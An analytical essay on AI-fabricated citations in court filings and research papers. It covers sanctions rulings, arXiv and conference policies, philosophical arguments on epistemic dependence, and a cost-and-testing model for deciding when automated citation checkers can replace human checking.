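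The best-known AI case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), applied this old rule. Lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for research when an airline asked the court to dismiss their client's injury claim. Their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of rulings like this one kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He relied heavily on the lawyers' bad faith after the challenge, so the ruling doesn't settle how much checking would have been reasonable.

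The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory, says that how much a lawyer has to check depends on the AI tool and the task, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. In one example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts, compared its summaries with the originals and found them accurate may not have to read every contract in the full set. This is similar to measuring a checker on known cases before relying on it for new ones. The opinion is stricter about court filings, where lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors before filing.

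A tool's reputation doesn't remove the need to check. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the established research service Westlaw. Vaquill reports that the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit said the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology ...".

### Reading in California, results in Florida

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court said lawyers have a fundamental duty to read the legal authorities they cite and determine that those authorities support their point. *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a July 2026 decision quoted at length in Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026), shows how strict this duty is. A lawyer used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial, then asked his paralegal to verify them.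 The paralegal thought he had already done so, and the brief reached the court with fictitious quotations.

The court said that the plan would have been inappropriate even without the misunderstanding, because no lawyer was ever going to read the cases. It added that the quotations should have made him suspicious, because they stated exactly the proposition he wanted and he hadn't found them when he researched the same issue earlier. He had to pay $1,500. If a paralegal's check can't replace the lawyer's reading, a program's check presumably can't either, however accurate the program is. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took a similar position in a 2026 order that binds later cases. The law firm Steptoe quotes the court's statement that a competent and diligent attorney "must also read and reason".

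Florida now requires anyone who signs a court filing to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida added this requirement in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), and it has applied since 15 June 2026, both to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. Signers already had to represent that they had read the filing, that to the best of their knowledge there were good grounds for it, and that they weren't filing it to cause delay. Unlike the representation about good grounds, the new one isn't limited to what the signer knows or believes.

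Suppose a lawyer runs a checker on 40 citations, reads none of the cases and signs. In Florida, what she represented about the citations is true if all 40 are real and accurate and false if even one is fake, however good the checker was. The judge could still consider the care she took, because the rule permits sanctions but doesn't require them. In California, she would breach the duty to read either way, although probably nobody would notice if all 40 citations were right.

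The Florida rule doesn't define "accurately cited". A wrong case name presumably violates that requirement. It is less clear whether citing a real case for something it doesn't establish also violates it, or violates only the weaker promise about good grounds. If only the weaker promise applies, the strict part of the rule requires little more than checking that the cited cases exist.

Florida's justices also barred local courts from making their own rules on disclosing AI use or certifying that AI-assisted filings are accurate. Several courts had made such rules, so lawyers' obligations varied from court to court. The new rule doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to citations invented by AI and by people.

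### Checking against authoritative sources in England

The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. The court said that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in court or to advise a client. The sources the judges listed were the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. In one of the two cases, a solicitor had relied on legal research done by his client.

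One error in the other case was a barrister's claim that the Housing Act requires a council to provide temporary accommodation while it reviews a decision about a homeless applicant. The section she cited is real, but under it the council "may" provide accommodation and doesn't have to. A simple lookup would confirm that the section exists and miss the mistake, which anyone who read the section would see.

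The judges didn't discuss whether a program could make the comparison. A tool that fetched each judgment from the National Archives and compared it with the lawyer's argument would arguably check the research against an authoritative source. But the lawyer would still have the duty to check, and would be to blame for anything the tool missed.

A pass from a checker could affect the penalty, though. A lawyer is in contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, only if she knows that the material is false or lacks an honest belief that it is true. Negligence isn't enough, so a lawyer who sincerely trusted a checker would have a good defence against contempt, but she could still face a costs order or a referral to her regulator. The judges added that public criticism alone would rarely be a sufficient response.

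### A check that never ran

In August 2026, lawyers for a homeowner in Los Angeles told a court that her insurer, State Farm, had cited cases that didn't exist. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* reports that one of State Farm's lawyers then confirmed that eight filings contained seven citations to nonexistent cases, along with some wrong case titles and quotations that weren't in the cases cited. She had used an AI platform called Irys. She wrote that she had thought it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and "performed an internal cite check", but she was mistaken. The lead trial lawyer hadn't known she was using AI, but he accepted full responsibility for the filings.

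The platform may have had a checker that she didn't use. Brinsa notes in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the current documentation for Irys describes a separate cite-check function, but it isn't known which features she had at the time. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the incident to 31 March, about four months before the homeowner's lawyers raised the problem in court. The judge imposed a sanction of $999.99, which is one cent below the amount at which California law requires a notice to the State Bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

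By her own account, the lawyer trusted a check that hadn't happened, rather than a bad checker. The case would be harder if she had run a well-tested checker, kept a record of the check and filed a fake citation that the checker had passed. She could then at least argue that her inquiry was reasonable under Rule 11.

### How many cases are there?

Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). With a few exceptions, it includes only cases where a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed. Most entries involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British list reached 100 suspected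 and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

The problem may be shrinking. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and only 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't consider the total large. He may well be right, though he has developed his own reference checker and offers demonstrations of it.

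The recent figures are also probably incomplete. Vaquill found 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. Since only 117 cases belong to the fourth quarter, at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier quarters. More cases from those quarters will probably be added, which would make the decline look smaller.

A fall in this count would also be weak evidence that subtler errors had declined, because the typical entry is a fabricated citation. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that later courts had set aside, or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. Briefs with these errors cite real cases, so they are much less likely to lead to a ruling about AI.

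### What arXiv can prove

In May 2026 arXiv announced that it would suspend authors for a year if they submitted papers with "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. According to The Next Web, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave examples including references to works that don't exist, a chatbot's remarks to the author left in the text, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers. A section chair must confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal.

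arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave more detail in July in an article by the CERN Courier (2026). A detection algorithm picks out suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses. After the year is up, an author can ask to return. In a number of cases arXiv will then accept only work that has already passed peer review, typically until the author has submitted three such papers. Co-authors normally share responsibility for the whole paper, unless somebody added their names without their consent. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration.

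One objection is that arXiv can enforce this rule only against the most careless authors. The Next Web points out that the rule won't catch fabricated data or claims that are plausible but wrong. Zhao and colleagues estimate that most invented references were getting past arXiv's moderators before the new penalty. Sigurðsson acknowledges that detection tools have a "short useful lifetime" because AI tools change and authors react to arXiv's measures.

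An author can also run an existence checker and delete every reference it flags without opening a single source. Her paper may then contain no incontrovertible evidence that she failed to check it. arXiv's policy makes her fully responsible for the content, however she produced it, but the suspension applies to a much narrower set of failures. Passing the checker would therefore greatly reduce her risk of suspension, but it wouldn't fulfil that responsibility.

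arXiv can enforce the narrow standard without software that detects AI-written text. Such software is unreliable, so if arXiv relied on it to enforce a broader ban on AI-written text, it would end up suspending some honest authors.

### Conferences and journals

The Association for Computational Linguistics went further, saying in a statement that it had rejected over 100 papers already accepted for its 2026 conference because they cited literature that doesn't exist. Reviewers had caught other papers with the same fault earlier. The organisers ran an automated system on the final versions, when the papers no longer had to be anonymous, and senior organisers examined every citation it flagged. They later decided that the rejected papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

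The statement requires authors to "manually confirm the existence and relevance of every cited source". Like California's reading requirement, this calls for a specific act. But the final check that led to the rejections tested only whether the works existed, so an author who broke the rule by citing 50 real papers without opening any of them would still have passed.

Journal bodies say more about who is responsible for a paper than about how to check it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, and the Committee on Publication Ethics both issued guidance on AI in 2023. They said that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work, and that human authors are responsible for the whole paper, including the parts a tool produced. The ICMJE also told authors to review AI output carefully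 because it can sound authoritative and still be wrong.

The ICMJE has long been more relaxed about the details of references, advising authors to verify them against either the original source or an electronic index such as PubMed. This amounts to checking that a reference exists, so the ICMJE in effect accepts a lookup for that one task, though it doesn't excuse an author whose lookup went wrong.

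### Does any of them accept a checker's pass?

None of these bodies has said that passing an automated check is enough for a citation in a court filing or a published paper. Someone who relied on such a check might still comply, depending on what the rule requires.

| Rule | What it demands | Could someone who relied only on a checker comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | A reasonable inquiry | Perhaps, if relying on the checker was reasonable |
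| California's duty to read | A lawyer's own reading | No |
| Florida Rule 2.515, new clause | Authorities that exist and are accurately cited | Yes, if the checker was right |
| *Ayinde* | A check against authoritative sources | Unsettled |
| arXiv's suspension rule | No incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output | Yes, if nothing obvious remains |
| ACL 2026 | Manual confirmation of every source | No |
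| ICMJE advice on reference details | Comparison with an index or the original | Probably, for those details only |

The American Bar Association's contract example comes closest to an official exception, but it depends on the lawyer having tested the tool herself. An older exception exists in everyday practice. Lawyers don't read every later decision to find out whether a case has been overturned. They look it up in a citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated it. Hicks notes that commercial citators have done this for decades. Human editors do much of the work behind them, so they are a precedent for relying on a well-maintained reference service more than for relying on a language model's judgment. Hicks describes a similar limit to the free lookup tool from her organisation, the Free Law Project. It can show that a case exists, but finding out whether the case supports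 the point "still takes a careful read".

Conferences and archives review a checker's flags more closely than its passes. ACL and ICLR used software to find suspect references and people to confirm them, and arXiv requires a section chair's agreement before it suspends anyone. This protects authors from false alarms, but it doesn't catch bad references that the software misses, because a reference that passes normally gets no second look at that stage. These institutions already rely on a checker's pass to decide which papers need no further screening, even though they don't let authors rely on one.

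## Would a reliable checker discharge the reader's duty?

Courts, archives and conferences wrote their rules for today's checkers, so those rules don't settle what a reader would owe if checkers became much better. Suppose a program costs a few pounds per report and makes fewer mistakes than a careful person about whether each source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether the claim is true. The reader's duty is to take due care that the work she relies on, or passes on, is right. Would running this checker fulfil that duty?

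### The argument that it would

A reader has a duty to take due care, but not to guarantee that a study is right, since even a perfect reader can rely on a study that later turns out to be wrong. Due care means using the most reliable practical method, which by assumption is now the checker. So a reader who runs the checker and acts on its results has done her duty, and she is being less careful if she overrules a result after a quick look of her own.

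People already rely on instruments and each other in this way. A nurse reads a thermometer without testing it in boiling water, a researcher uses a colleague's measurements, and a student trusts an article because it passed peer review.

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that such reliance is rational and often unavoidable. He considers a layman who believes a claim only because he has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. Hardwig thinks this belief is rational even though the layman hasn't done the research, may be unable to do it, and may not understand the expert's evidence. Otherwise, the more a society found out, the less rational its members would be, because each of them could examine only a small part of the evidence. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs.

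Experts are in the same position for much of their own work. Hardwig's example is a physics article from 1983 with 99 authors. Building the equipment and collecting the data each took about 50 person-years. One group then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors could not have explained how the team arrived at a given number.

Hardwig also says that a layman who disagrees with an expert may raise objections but must let the expert judge them. Suppose the checker is wrong about 2 per cent of claims and the reader is wrong about 10 per cent, independently. In 1,000 claims they would disagree about 116, and the checker would be right about 98 of those, so the reader should usually defer to it. But the checker would be wrong about the other 18, or 16 per cent. It is therefore nearly eight times as likely to be wrong when the reader disagrees with it as it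 is overall, which is a good reason to look again.

If the checker and a careful person together are more reliable than the checker alone, and the reader can use both, due care seems to require both, which is a problem for the argument as it stands. The argument works better if due care means using a method that is reliable enough for what is at stake. That version also covers the case where even the best available checker is bad, and a careful reader shouldn't rely on the report at all.

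Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence. This condition matters more for AI research outputs than for journal articles. If the council's report cites Marlow and Dietz, the chain ends with two researchers who counted deaths. But if it cites another AI-written report, which cites a third, every citation could pass a support check even if nobody counted the deaths.

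### Who answers for a mistake?

Nobody can fine a program, suspend it or strike it off a register, so if a checker passes a false claim and people get hurt, a person has to answer for it. It may seem that only someone who checked the claim herself can do so.

Jessica, a contributor to Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, defended personal accountability in *Machine learning research is not serious research* after people found invented references in NeurIPS papers. She thinks conferences should treat an invented reference as seriously as an invented experimental result, even if it got in by accident. If conferences tolerate them, she argues, authors will keep testing how much responsibility they can hand over to models.

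A person can still answer for a check she didn't do herself. A restaurant owner is liable for food her staff prepared, and courts hold lawyers responsible for research a trainee did. Jessica's complaint is about authors who leave no time to check what a model gives them, and an author who ran a reliable checker would at least have checked. Liability also gives the author a reason to choose a good checker and to notice if it gets worse.

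Whether this is responsibility in name only depends on what answering for a mistake involves. Someone who never opened the sources can still pay compensation, withdraw the report and change her checker. But her only explanation for why the claim seemed right is that a well-tested program passed it. Most people would accept that explanation for a wrong page number, but probably not for the one claim on which the council had based its decision.

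The person responsible needn't be the reader, either. In the comments under Jessica's post, Gelman objected to the idea that he should filter every paper for fakes, which he compared to checking every ten-dollar bill he receives. His comparison suits published papers, because they have authors and a journal responsible for them. An AI-written report often has neither, so the duty falls on whoever first passes it on.

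### Who checks the checker?

In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) argues that nobody has the right to believe something just because a speaker has said it. The hearer must always assess whether the speaker is trustworthy, by which Fricker means sincere and competent on the subject. She has to stay alert for signs that he isn't, though she doesn't have to vet him extensively. She can assume he is competent on everyday matters, such as his name or what he had for breakfast, unless something seems wrong, but on subjects where people are often mistaken, she needs specific knowledge of how competent he is.

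Research claims are mostly about subjects of that kind. A reader can't judge a program's reliability from its manner, because it displays the same green tick whether it is right or wrong. Somebody therefore has to check the checker, and human checking may seem only to have moved from the research to the checker.

People can test a checker without repeating all of its work, though. If they establish the truth about 500 citations and the checker does well on them, readers can use it on the next 50,000 similar citations without opening those sources. Fricker's account allows for this, since a hearer has grounds to trust a speaker who has often proved right. She also wants the evidence about the speaker to be separate from the evidence for the claim. A planted-error test meets that condition because it measures the checker on other claims, so no one needs to know whether the reader's claim is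 true.

The testing doesn't have to go on forever either. On Fricker's view, a hearer needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular occasion, not proof that people in general are reliable. Similarly, the testers can open the cited papers and use reference works they already trust without first showing that the whole literature is sound.

Fricker considers a track record second best to an explanation of why the speaker gets things right, and thinks the explanation should take precedence when the two conflict. Such an explanation exists for a DOI lookup or a proof assistant. For a language model that judges whether a page supports a claim, there is mostly a track record, which may no longer apply once the developer changes the model or the reader asks about a different subject.

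Few readers could run the test themselves, so they would have to rely on whoever did. Hardwig points out that asking one expert about another only extends and refines a layman's dependence on experts. He also notes that doubts about an expert's honesty or motives matter more to a layman than to a colleague, because a colleague can judge the work directly. A reader who can't follow a test's statistics can still ask whether the company that sells the checker ran the test.

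The reader would also have to stay alert, as Fricker asks of any hearer. For example, she would need to notice if the check hadn't run on this version of the report, or if a claim that passed seemed wildly unlikely. Scientists behave similarly. According to Hardwig, they repeat other people's experiments only if the result is important and something about it seems fishy. Needless suspicion does less harm here than it does between people. Cardiff University's *The Potential Pitfalls of Thinking for Yourself* argues that refusing to trust a person without good reason is disrespectful, but that concern doesn't apply when a reader opens a source to check a program's work.

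### Does the reader need to understand?

Another reason to check by hand is that people learn from it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. After somebody solves a famous problem, mathematicians normally discuss and simplify the solution for years, until students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy this process.

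The Fields medallists are writing about solving problems, but their argument could also apply to checking. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with them that people learn even from failed attempts. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. He made no progress on the theorem, but when his teachers later covered such sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

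An experiment at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) showed that some authors understand little of the papers they submit. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of the editors-in-chief, picked ten submissions that were about to be rejected without review and asked their authors to talk to him. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up, so Shah met authors from the other seven. This account comes from *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

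One paper's author answered every question. For three other papers, the authors could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. For the last three, the authors couldn't answer basic questions. In two of these cases they seemed to understand almost nothing of what they had submitted, and in the third they couldn't find where the paper supported key results stated in its abstract.

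The experiment is weak evidence that checking produces understanding. The sample was small and informal, it included only papers that the journal already thought poor, and Shah didn't compare authors who checked their work by hand with authors who used software. The experiment does show that understanding doesn't guarantee a correct result, because the paper whose author answered every question had a major error in one of its main conclusions.

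*greCAPTCHA* (2026), by Shah and three colleagues, proposes a supervised exam in which authors answer questions about their own papers. In a trial, 31 researchers each took it on their own paper and on an unfamiliar one. 机器之心 reports that a randomly picked own-paper score was higher than an unfamiliar-paper score about 90 per cent of the time. One participant had an AI system explain the unfamiliar paper from start to finish beforehand, but scored only 1.3 on it, against 51 on their own. That suggests an AI explanation is a poor substitute for doing the work, although this was one person, and writing a paper teaches far more than checking one. The exam isn't ready to be used for enforcement, since even at its best it might misjudge about one genuine author in five.

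How much a reader learns from checking depends on what she checks. Looking up 50 DOIs would teach the council clerk nothing about road safety. If she opened Marlow and Dietz's paper to compare it with the report, she might notice that the city they studied had also installed speed bumps.

Even so, people need understanding only for some uses. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. He sees building on a machine-checked proof as the same practice. Gowers declined to sign partly because he thinks mathematicians differ in whether they solve problems to gain understanding or seek understanding to solve problems, and he doesn't want to call either attitude wrong.

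Many of Hardwig's 99 physicists would have failed Shah's interview on parts of their own article, but someone on the team understood each part. *greCAPTCHA* allows for this by fitting its questions to what each author contributed. But the three TMLR papers whose authors failed on the basics each had a single author, so probably nobody else understood them.

### Is the claim right for her purpose?

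A checker can establish that a claim is true without establishing whether it is useful to the reader. For example, most of the people injured in the clerk's town may be cyclists, while Marlow and Dietz counted only pedestrians. Hardwig's case for deferring to experts doesn't extend to usefulness, because although an expert can judge better than a layman whether a claim is true, the layman usually knows better what she needs it for.

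The clerk could, however, tell the checker the size of the town, the decision the council faces and the consequences of getting it wrong. The checker could then warn her that the study covers a city of two million and leaves out cyclists, and it might do this more reliably than she would. Her duty would be to describe her purpose properly, which takes a few minutes.

This works less well if she doesn't know what matters until she reads the evidence. She may not think to mention that the main road is a bus route until she learns that the study excluded bus routes. A checker also can't find out how much risk of error is acceptable, because that is a choice. One council might want near-certainty before it changes a speed limit, while another might act on even odds if the change could save a life.

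### If the checker never erred

If a checker were never wrong about a claim, readers would no longer need to reopen sources to catch its mistakes, even when a claim seemed suspicious. There would also be no false claims to punish anyone for, though people would still be accountable for how they used the true ones.

Even with a reliable checker, the reader would still need grounds for trusting it. If she trusted a perfect checker that nobody had tested, she would be right every time, but by Fricker's standard she would still be gullible. She would need evidence that the checker was reliable, and checking one report by hand would be a poor way to get it.

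Perfect accuracy wouldn't give the reader any understanding, or give the checking program any information about what she plans to do. A report could also contain only true claims and still leave out the six studies the council most needs to know about.

### A casual reader, a scholar and a doctor

Someone who reads a report on speed limits out of curiosity could rely completely on a well-tested checker. If one of the report's 300 claims is false, she will be slightly wrong about something she won't act on, and opening the sources would take her several evenings. She needs only as much understanding as she wants. Her position changes if she posts a claim from the report to thousands of people, since some may act on it.

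A scholar who cites the report vouches for its claims. For background claims, a pass from the checker should be enough. Hardwig observes that most footnotes are appeals to authority, so scholars often act as laymen in their own work. But if her argument depends on a claim, she has to be able to defend it, and a pass won't help her explain to a colleague why the study fits her case. She should read the study and cite it directly, so that her readers can find the people who hold the evidence. TMLR similarly lets its reviewers use a language model to look up notation but expects them to form their own understanding of the paper.

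Scholars also have a reason to read sources for the sake of other scholars. Dellsén argues in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* that people should sometimes think for themselves to benefit the group. Suppose 20 scholars cite a false claim that the checker passed. If they all rely on the checker, none will find the mistake. If each opens the source and has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. This reason gets weaker as the checker's errors become rarer.

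Suppose a doctor uses an AI-written report to set a drug dose for a patient with weak kidneys. Hardwig would advise the patient against reading up on the problem and diagnosing himself, so the patient relies on the doctor. The doctor can't check all 300 claims in the report, but she can open the one source that the dose depends on. Suppose that 1 in 200 of the claims the checker passes is wrong, and that ten minutes with the source would reveal half of those errors. Doing this for 400 patients would take about 67 hours and prevent one wrong dose on average, which is worthwhile if a wrong dose can kill. If only 1 in 20,000 were wrong, preventing one wrong dose would take about 6,700 hours, and her patients would gain more if she spent that time treating them.

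A good enough checker could therefore save her from rereading the source, but she would still have other work to do. The trial behind the dose may have excluded people with weak kidneys, and the checker can't detect that this patient is one of them unless it has his records. She also needs to know why the report recommends a lower dose than usual, because the reason will help her judge whether the drug is to blame if he gets worse on the third day.

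## What evidence would justify dropping the human check?

The doctor's decision about rereading the source depended on a calculation with hypothetical numbers. Researchers can estimate real ones and use them together to test whether a checker is reliable enough.

### How many bad claims get through?

Judging by the scores that Huang and colleagues published, DeepFact-Eval running on GPT-5 misses about a fifth of unsupported claims. If a report had 100 claims and 27 were unsupported, an average of 72.5 claims would pass, of which 5.4 would be unsupported, a remaining error rate of about 7.4 per cent. This rate is calculated rather than measured, and it depends on how often the writer makes unsupported claims. If only 10 per cent of the claims were unsupported, it would be 2.4 per cent.

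Yue and colleagues report newer results for FactReview, their system for checking papers, running on GPT-5.5. Across 300 papers, it marked 207 of 3,050 flawed or questionable claims as supported, or 6.8 per cent. Two general-purpose agents given the same instructions, Codex and Claude Code, missed 15.3 and 16.8 per cent. FactReview also marked 3,130 sound claims as supported, so about 6 per cent of the claims it marked as supported were flawed or questionable.

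That share was 13 per cent (65 of 508) for the 52 AI-generated papers in the set, although the miss rate was only 8.4 per cent. The share was so high because more than half of the claims annotators settled in those papers were flawed or questionable. Yue and colleagues chose papers partly by how many problems reviewers had raised, so other AI-written papers may do better.

### When does a hand check pay?

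Suppose that a claim has passed the checker. Checking it by hand is worthwhile if

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c*

where *p* is the remaining error rate, *d* is the share of those errors that a person would catch, *L* is the cost of an error and *c* is the cost of the hand check. The left side is the average loss that the hand check prevents.

If *p* = 0.074, *d* = 0.8 and *c* = $30, about what Huang and colleagues paid their experts per hour, the hand check prevents an average loss of 0.059*L*. It therefore pays for itself if an error would cost more than about $500. If *p* fell tenfold, that threshold would rise to about $5,000.

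| Remaining error rate | Threshold if a person catches 80% | Threshold if a person catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | $510 | $810 |
| 0.74% | $5,100 | $8,100 |
| 0.074% | $51,000 | $81,000 |

The value of 0.8 for *d* is probably too high, because *d* applies only to errors that the checker has already missed. In Huang and colleagues' first audit round, the experts ended up right about only 19 (49 per cent) of the 39 planted items that the agent got wrong. Some of the 39 may have been false alarms, so this figure is only a rough guide.

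Evidence from medicine is more discouraging about human checkers. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2 per cent of cases and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 per cent. If the reviewer was always right, the clinicians noticed only about a quarter of the errors. The vendor has an interest in that comparison. But if *d* really is that low, a hand check at today's *p* is worth doing only when an error would cost more than about $1,600, so poor human checking is a reason to drop the human check sooner.

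A person can also do harm by rejecting claims that are right. Suppose that *p* has fallen to 0.74 per cent and she wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good claims. In 1,000 passed claims, she would catch about 6 errors and throw out about 10 good claims. The rule then needs another term:

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *K*

Here *f* is her false alarm rate and *K* is the harm from losing a good claim. As checkers improve, the left side shrinks and the new term hardly changes, so at some point a hand check would make the report worse even if it took no time or money.

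The cost of an error varies from claim to claim, so the rule may justify dropping the human check for some claims in a report but not for others. Suppose the council's decision depends on 10 of the report's 300 claims. An error in one of those 10 would cost $20,000, and an error in any of the others would cost $50. At today's *p*, checking one of the 10 costs $30 and prevents an average loss of about $1,200. Checking the other 290 would cost $8,700 and prevent losses of about $860. The clerk should therefore check the 10 by hand and rely on the machine for the rest. If *p* fell tenfold, she should still check the 10. If it fell a hundredfold, each $30 check would prevent an average loss of only $12, and she could stop.

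*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) recommends something similar for medical researchers who use language models to copy data out of studies. It sorts the types of data into three tiers and matches the level of automation to each tier's difficulty and risk.

Some errors cost so much that no practical test could justify dropping the hand check. If an error would cost $5 million, *p* would have to be below about 1 in 133,000. To show that, an audit would have to check about 400,000 passed claims and find no errors.

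### How large must the test be?

Testers can estimate a checker's miss rate with little work by planting errors, because they only have to confirm that each change made a claim wrong. If the miss rate is *m*, the chance that the checker catches all *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1 per cent and 300 errors, that chance is about 5 per cent. Catching all 300 is therefore good evidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent.

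If an automated check misses none of *n* errors, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 errors with no misses. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version for other confidence levels, and for 99 per cent the 3 becomes about 4.6.

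These are minimum numbers, and a good checker could still fail the test. A checker with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent has a 22 per cent chance of catching all 300 errors. If the testers allow one miss, they need about 475 errors to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. A checker with a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent would pass that test 92 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the 300-error test.

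The council's target value of *p* determines how large the test must be. If 27 per cent of claims are unsupported and the checker passes 92 per cent of the supported ones, cutting *p* tenfold requires a miss rate of about 1.9 per cent. To show that, the checker would have to catch about 160 planted errors without a miss. Showing a hundredfold cut would require about 1,600.

A checker that misunderstands a report's topic may miss several of its errors, so misses in the same report are not fully independent. Huang and colleagues allow for this by treating the report, not the claim, as the unit when they calculate uncertainty. Suppose that testers plant 20 errors in each of 15 reports, and the correlation between misses in the same report is 0.1. The 300 errors then carry about as much information as 103 independent ones. Even if the checker catches them all, testers can conclude only that its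 miss rate is below about 3 per cent. Spreading the 300 errors over more reports would recover most of the lost information.

People can also measure *p* directly by auditing a random sample of passed claims. This doesn't depend on planted errors being realistic, but it costs more. At $30 a claim, 300 audits cost $9,000 and 3,000 cost $90,000. An audit of 300 claims that finds no errors puts the upper limit on *p* at 1 per cent, or 2 per cent if the auditors catch only half of the errors. One council couldn't afford many audits, but the developer of a checker or a group of libraries could run one large test for thousands of readers.

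### Does the test match real use?

If an automated checker catches every crude error in a test, that is weak evidence for dropping the human check. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a similar warning about drug trials that report no serious side effects. Readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied.

The planted errors should resemble those made by the AI writer in use. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) examined which checks exposed the false claims of four AI writers. Matching claims against a store of official facts exposed 74.6 per cent of Codex's false claims. For Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, looking up the source text exposed between 61 and 65 per cent. A test built from Codex's errors would therefore mostly measure how well a checker matches claims to official facts, and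 a checker that reads sources badly could still pass.

A council should also want to see results on transport research, because the miss rate can vary with the topic. FactReview's ranged from 4.4 per cent on papers accepted by the ICLR conference to 9.5 per cent on papers from *Nature Communications*. It was 6.2 per cent on papers first released after January 2026, so recent work isn't always harder to check, although the language models Kim and colleagues tested wrongly flagged many recent references.

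A checker needs to be tested on the whole chain, from a claim to its citation, the passage in the source and the source's reliability. It could do well on each step separately and still make too many errors overall. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the whole chain.

Nobody can certify an error rate lower than that of the labels used to measure it. When Huang and colleagues' experts rejudged ordinary claims about a month later, with the agents' verdicts in view, they agreed with their own earlier labels 92.7 per cent of the time. The 7.3 per cent disagreement is about as large as the remaining error rate that the labels help to measure. In Yue and colleagues' study, two annotators chose the same one of four labels for 82.6 per cent of 500 claims. Planted errors have much better labels, but in a test meant to show a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, somebody would still need to recheck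 every apparent miss.

Test sets can also leak their answers. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a claim-checking system entered in a research competition. The system's developers noticed that the order of the released data revealed the labels, and they corrected for this. A developer who hadn't noticed could have published an excellent score for a checker that learned the order.

The checker should also make different mistakes from the writer. If their errors are correlated, the checker can score well on a test and still miss the errors in that writer's reports. Testers have to repeat the test after every model update, because a model with the same name can have a different error rate a few months later. Manufacturers have a similar rule for inspecting parts, which is that inspecting either every part or none is cheapest, depending on the defect rate. That rule works only while the production process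 is stable, and AI models change often.

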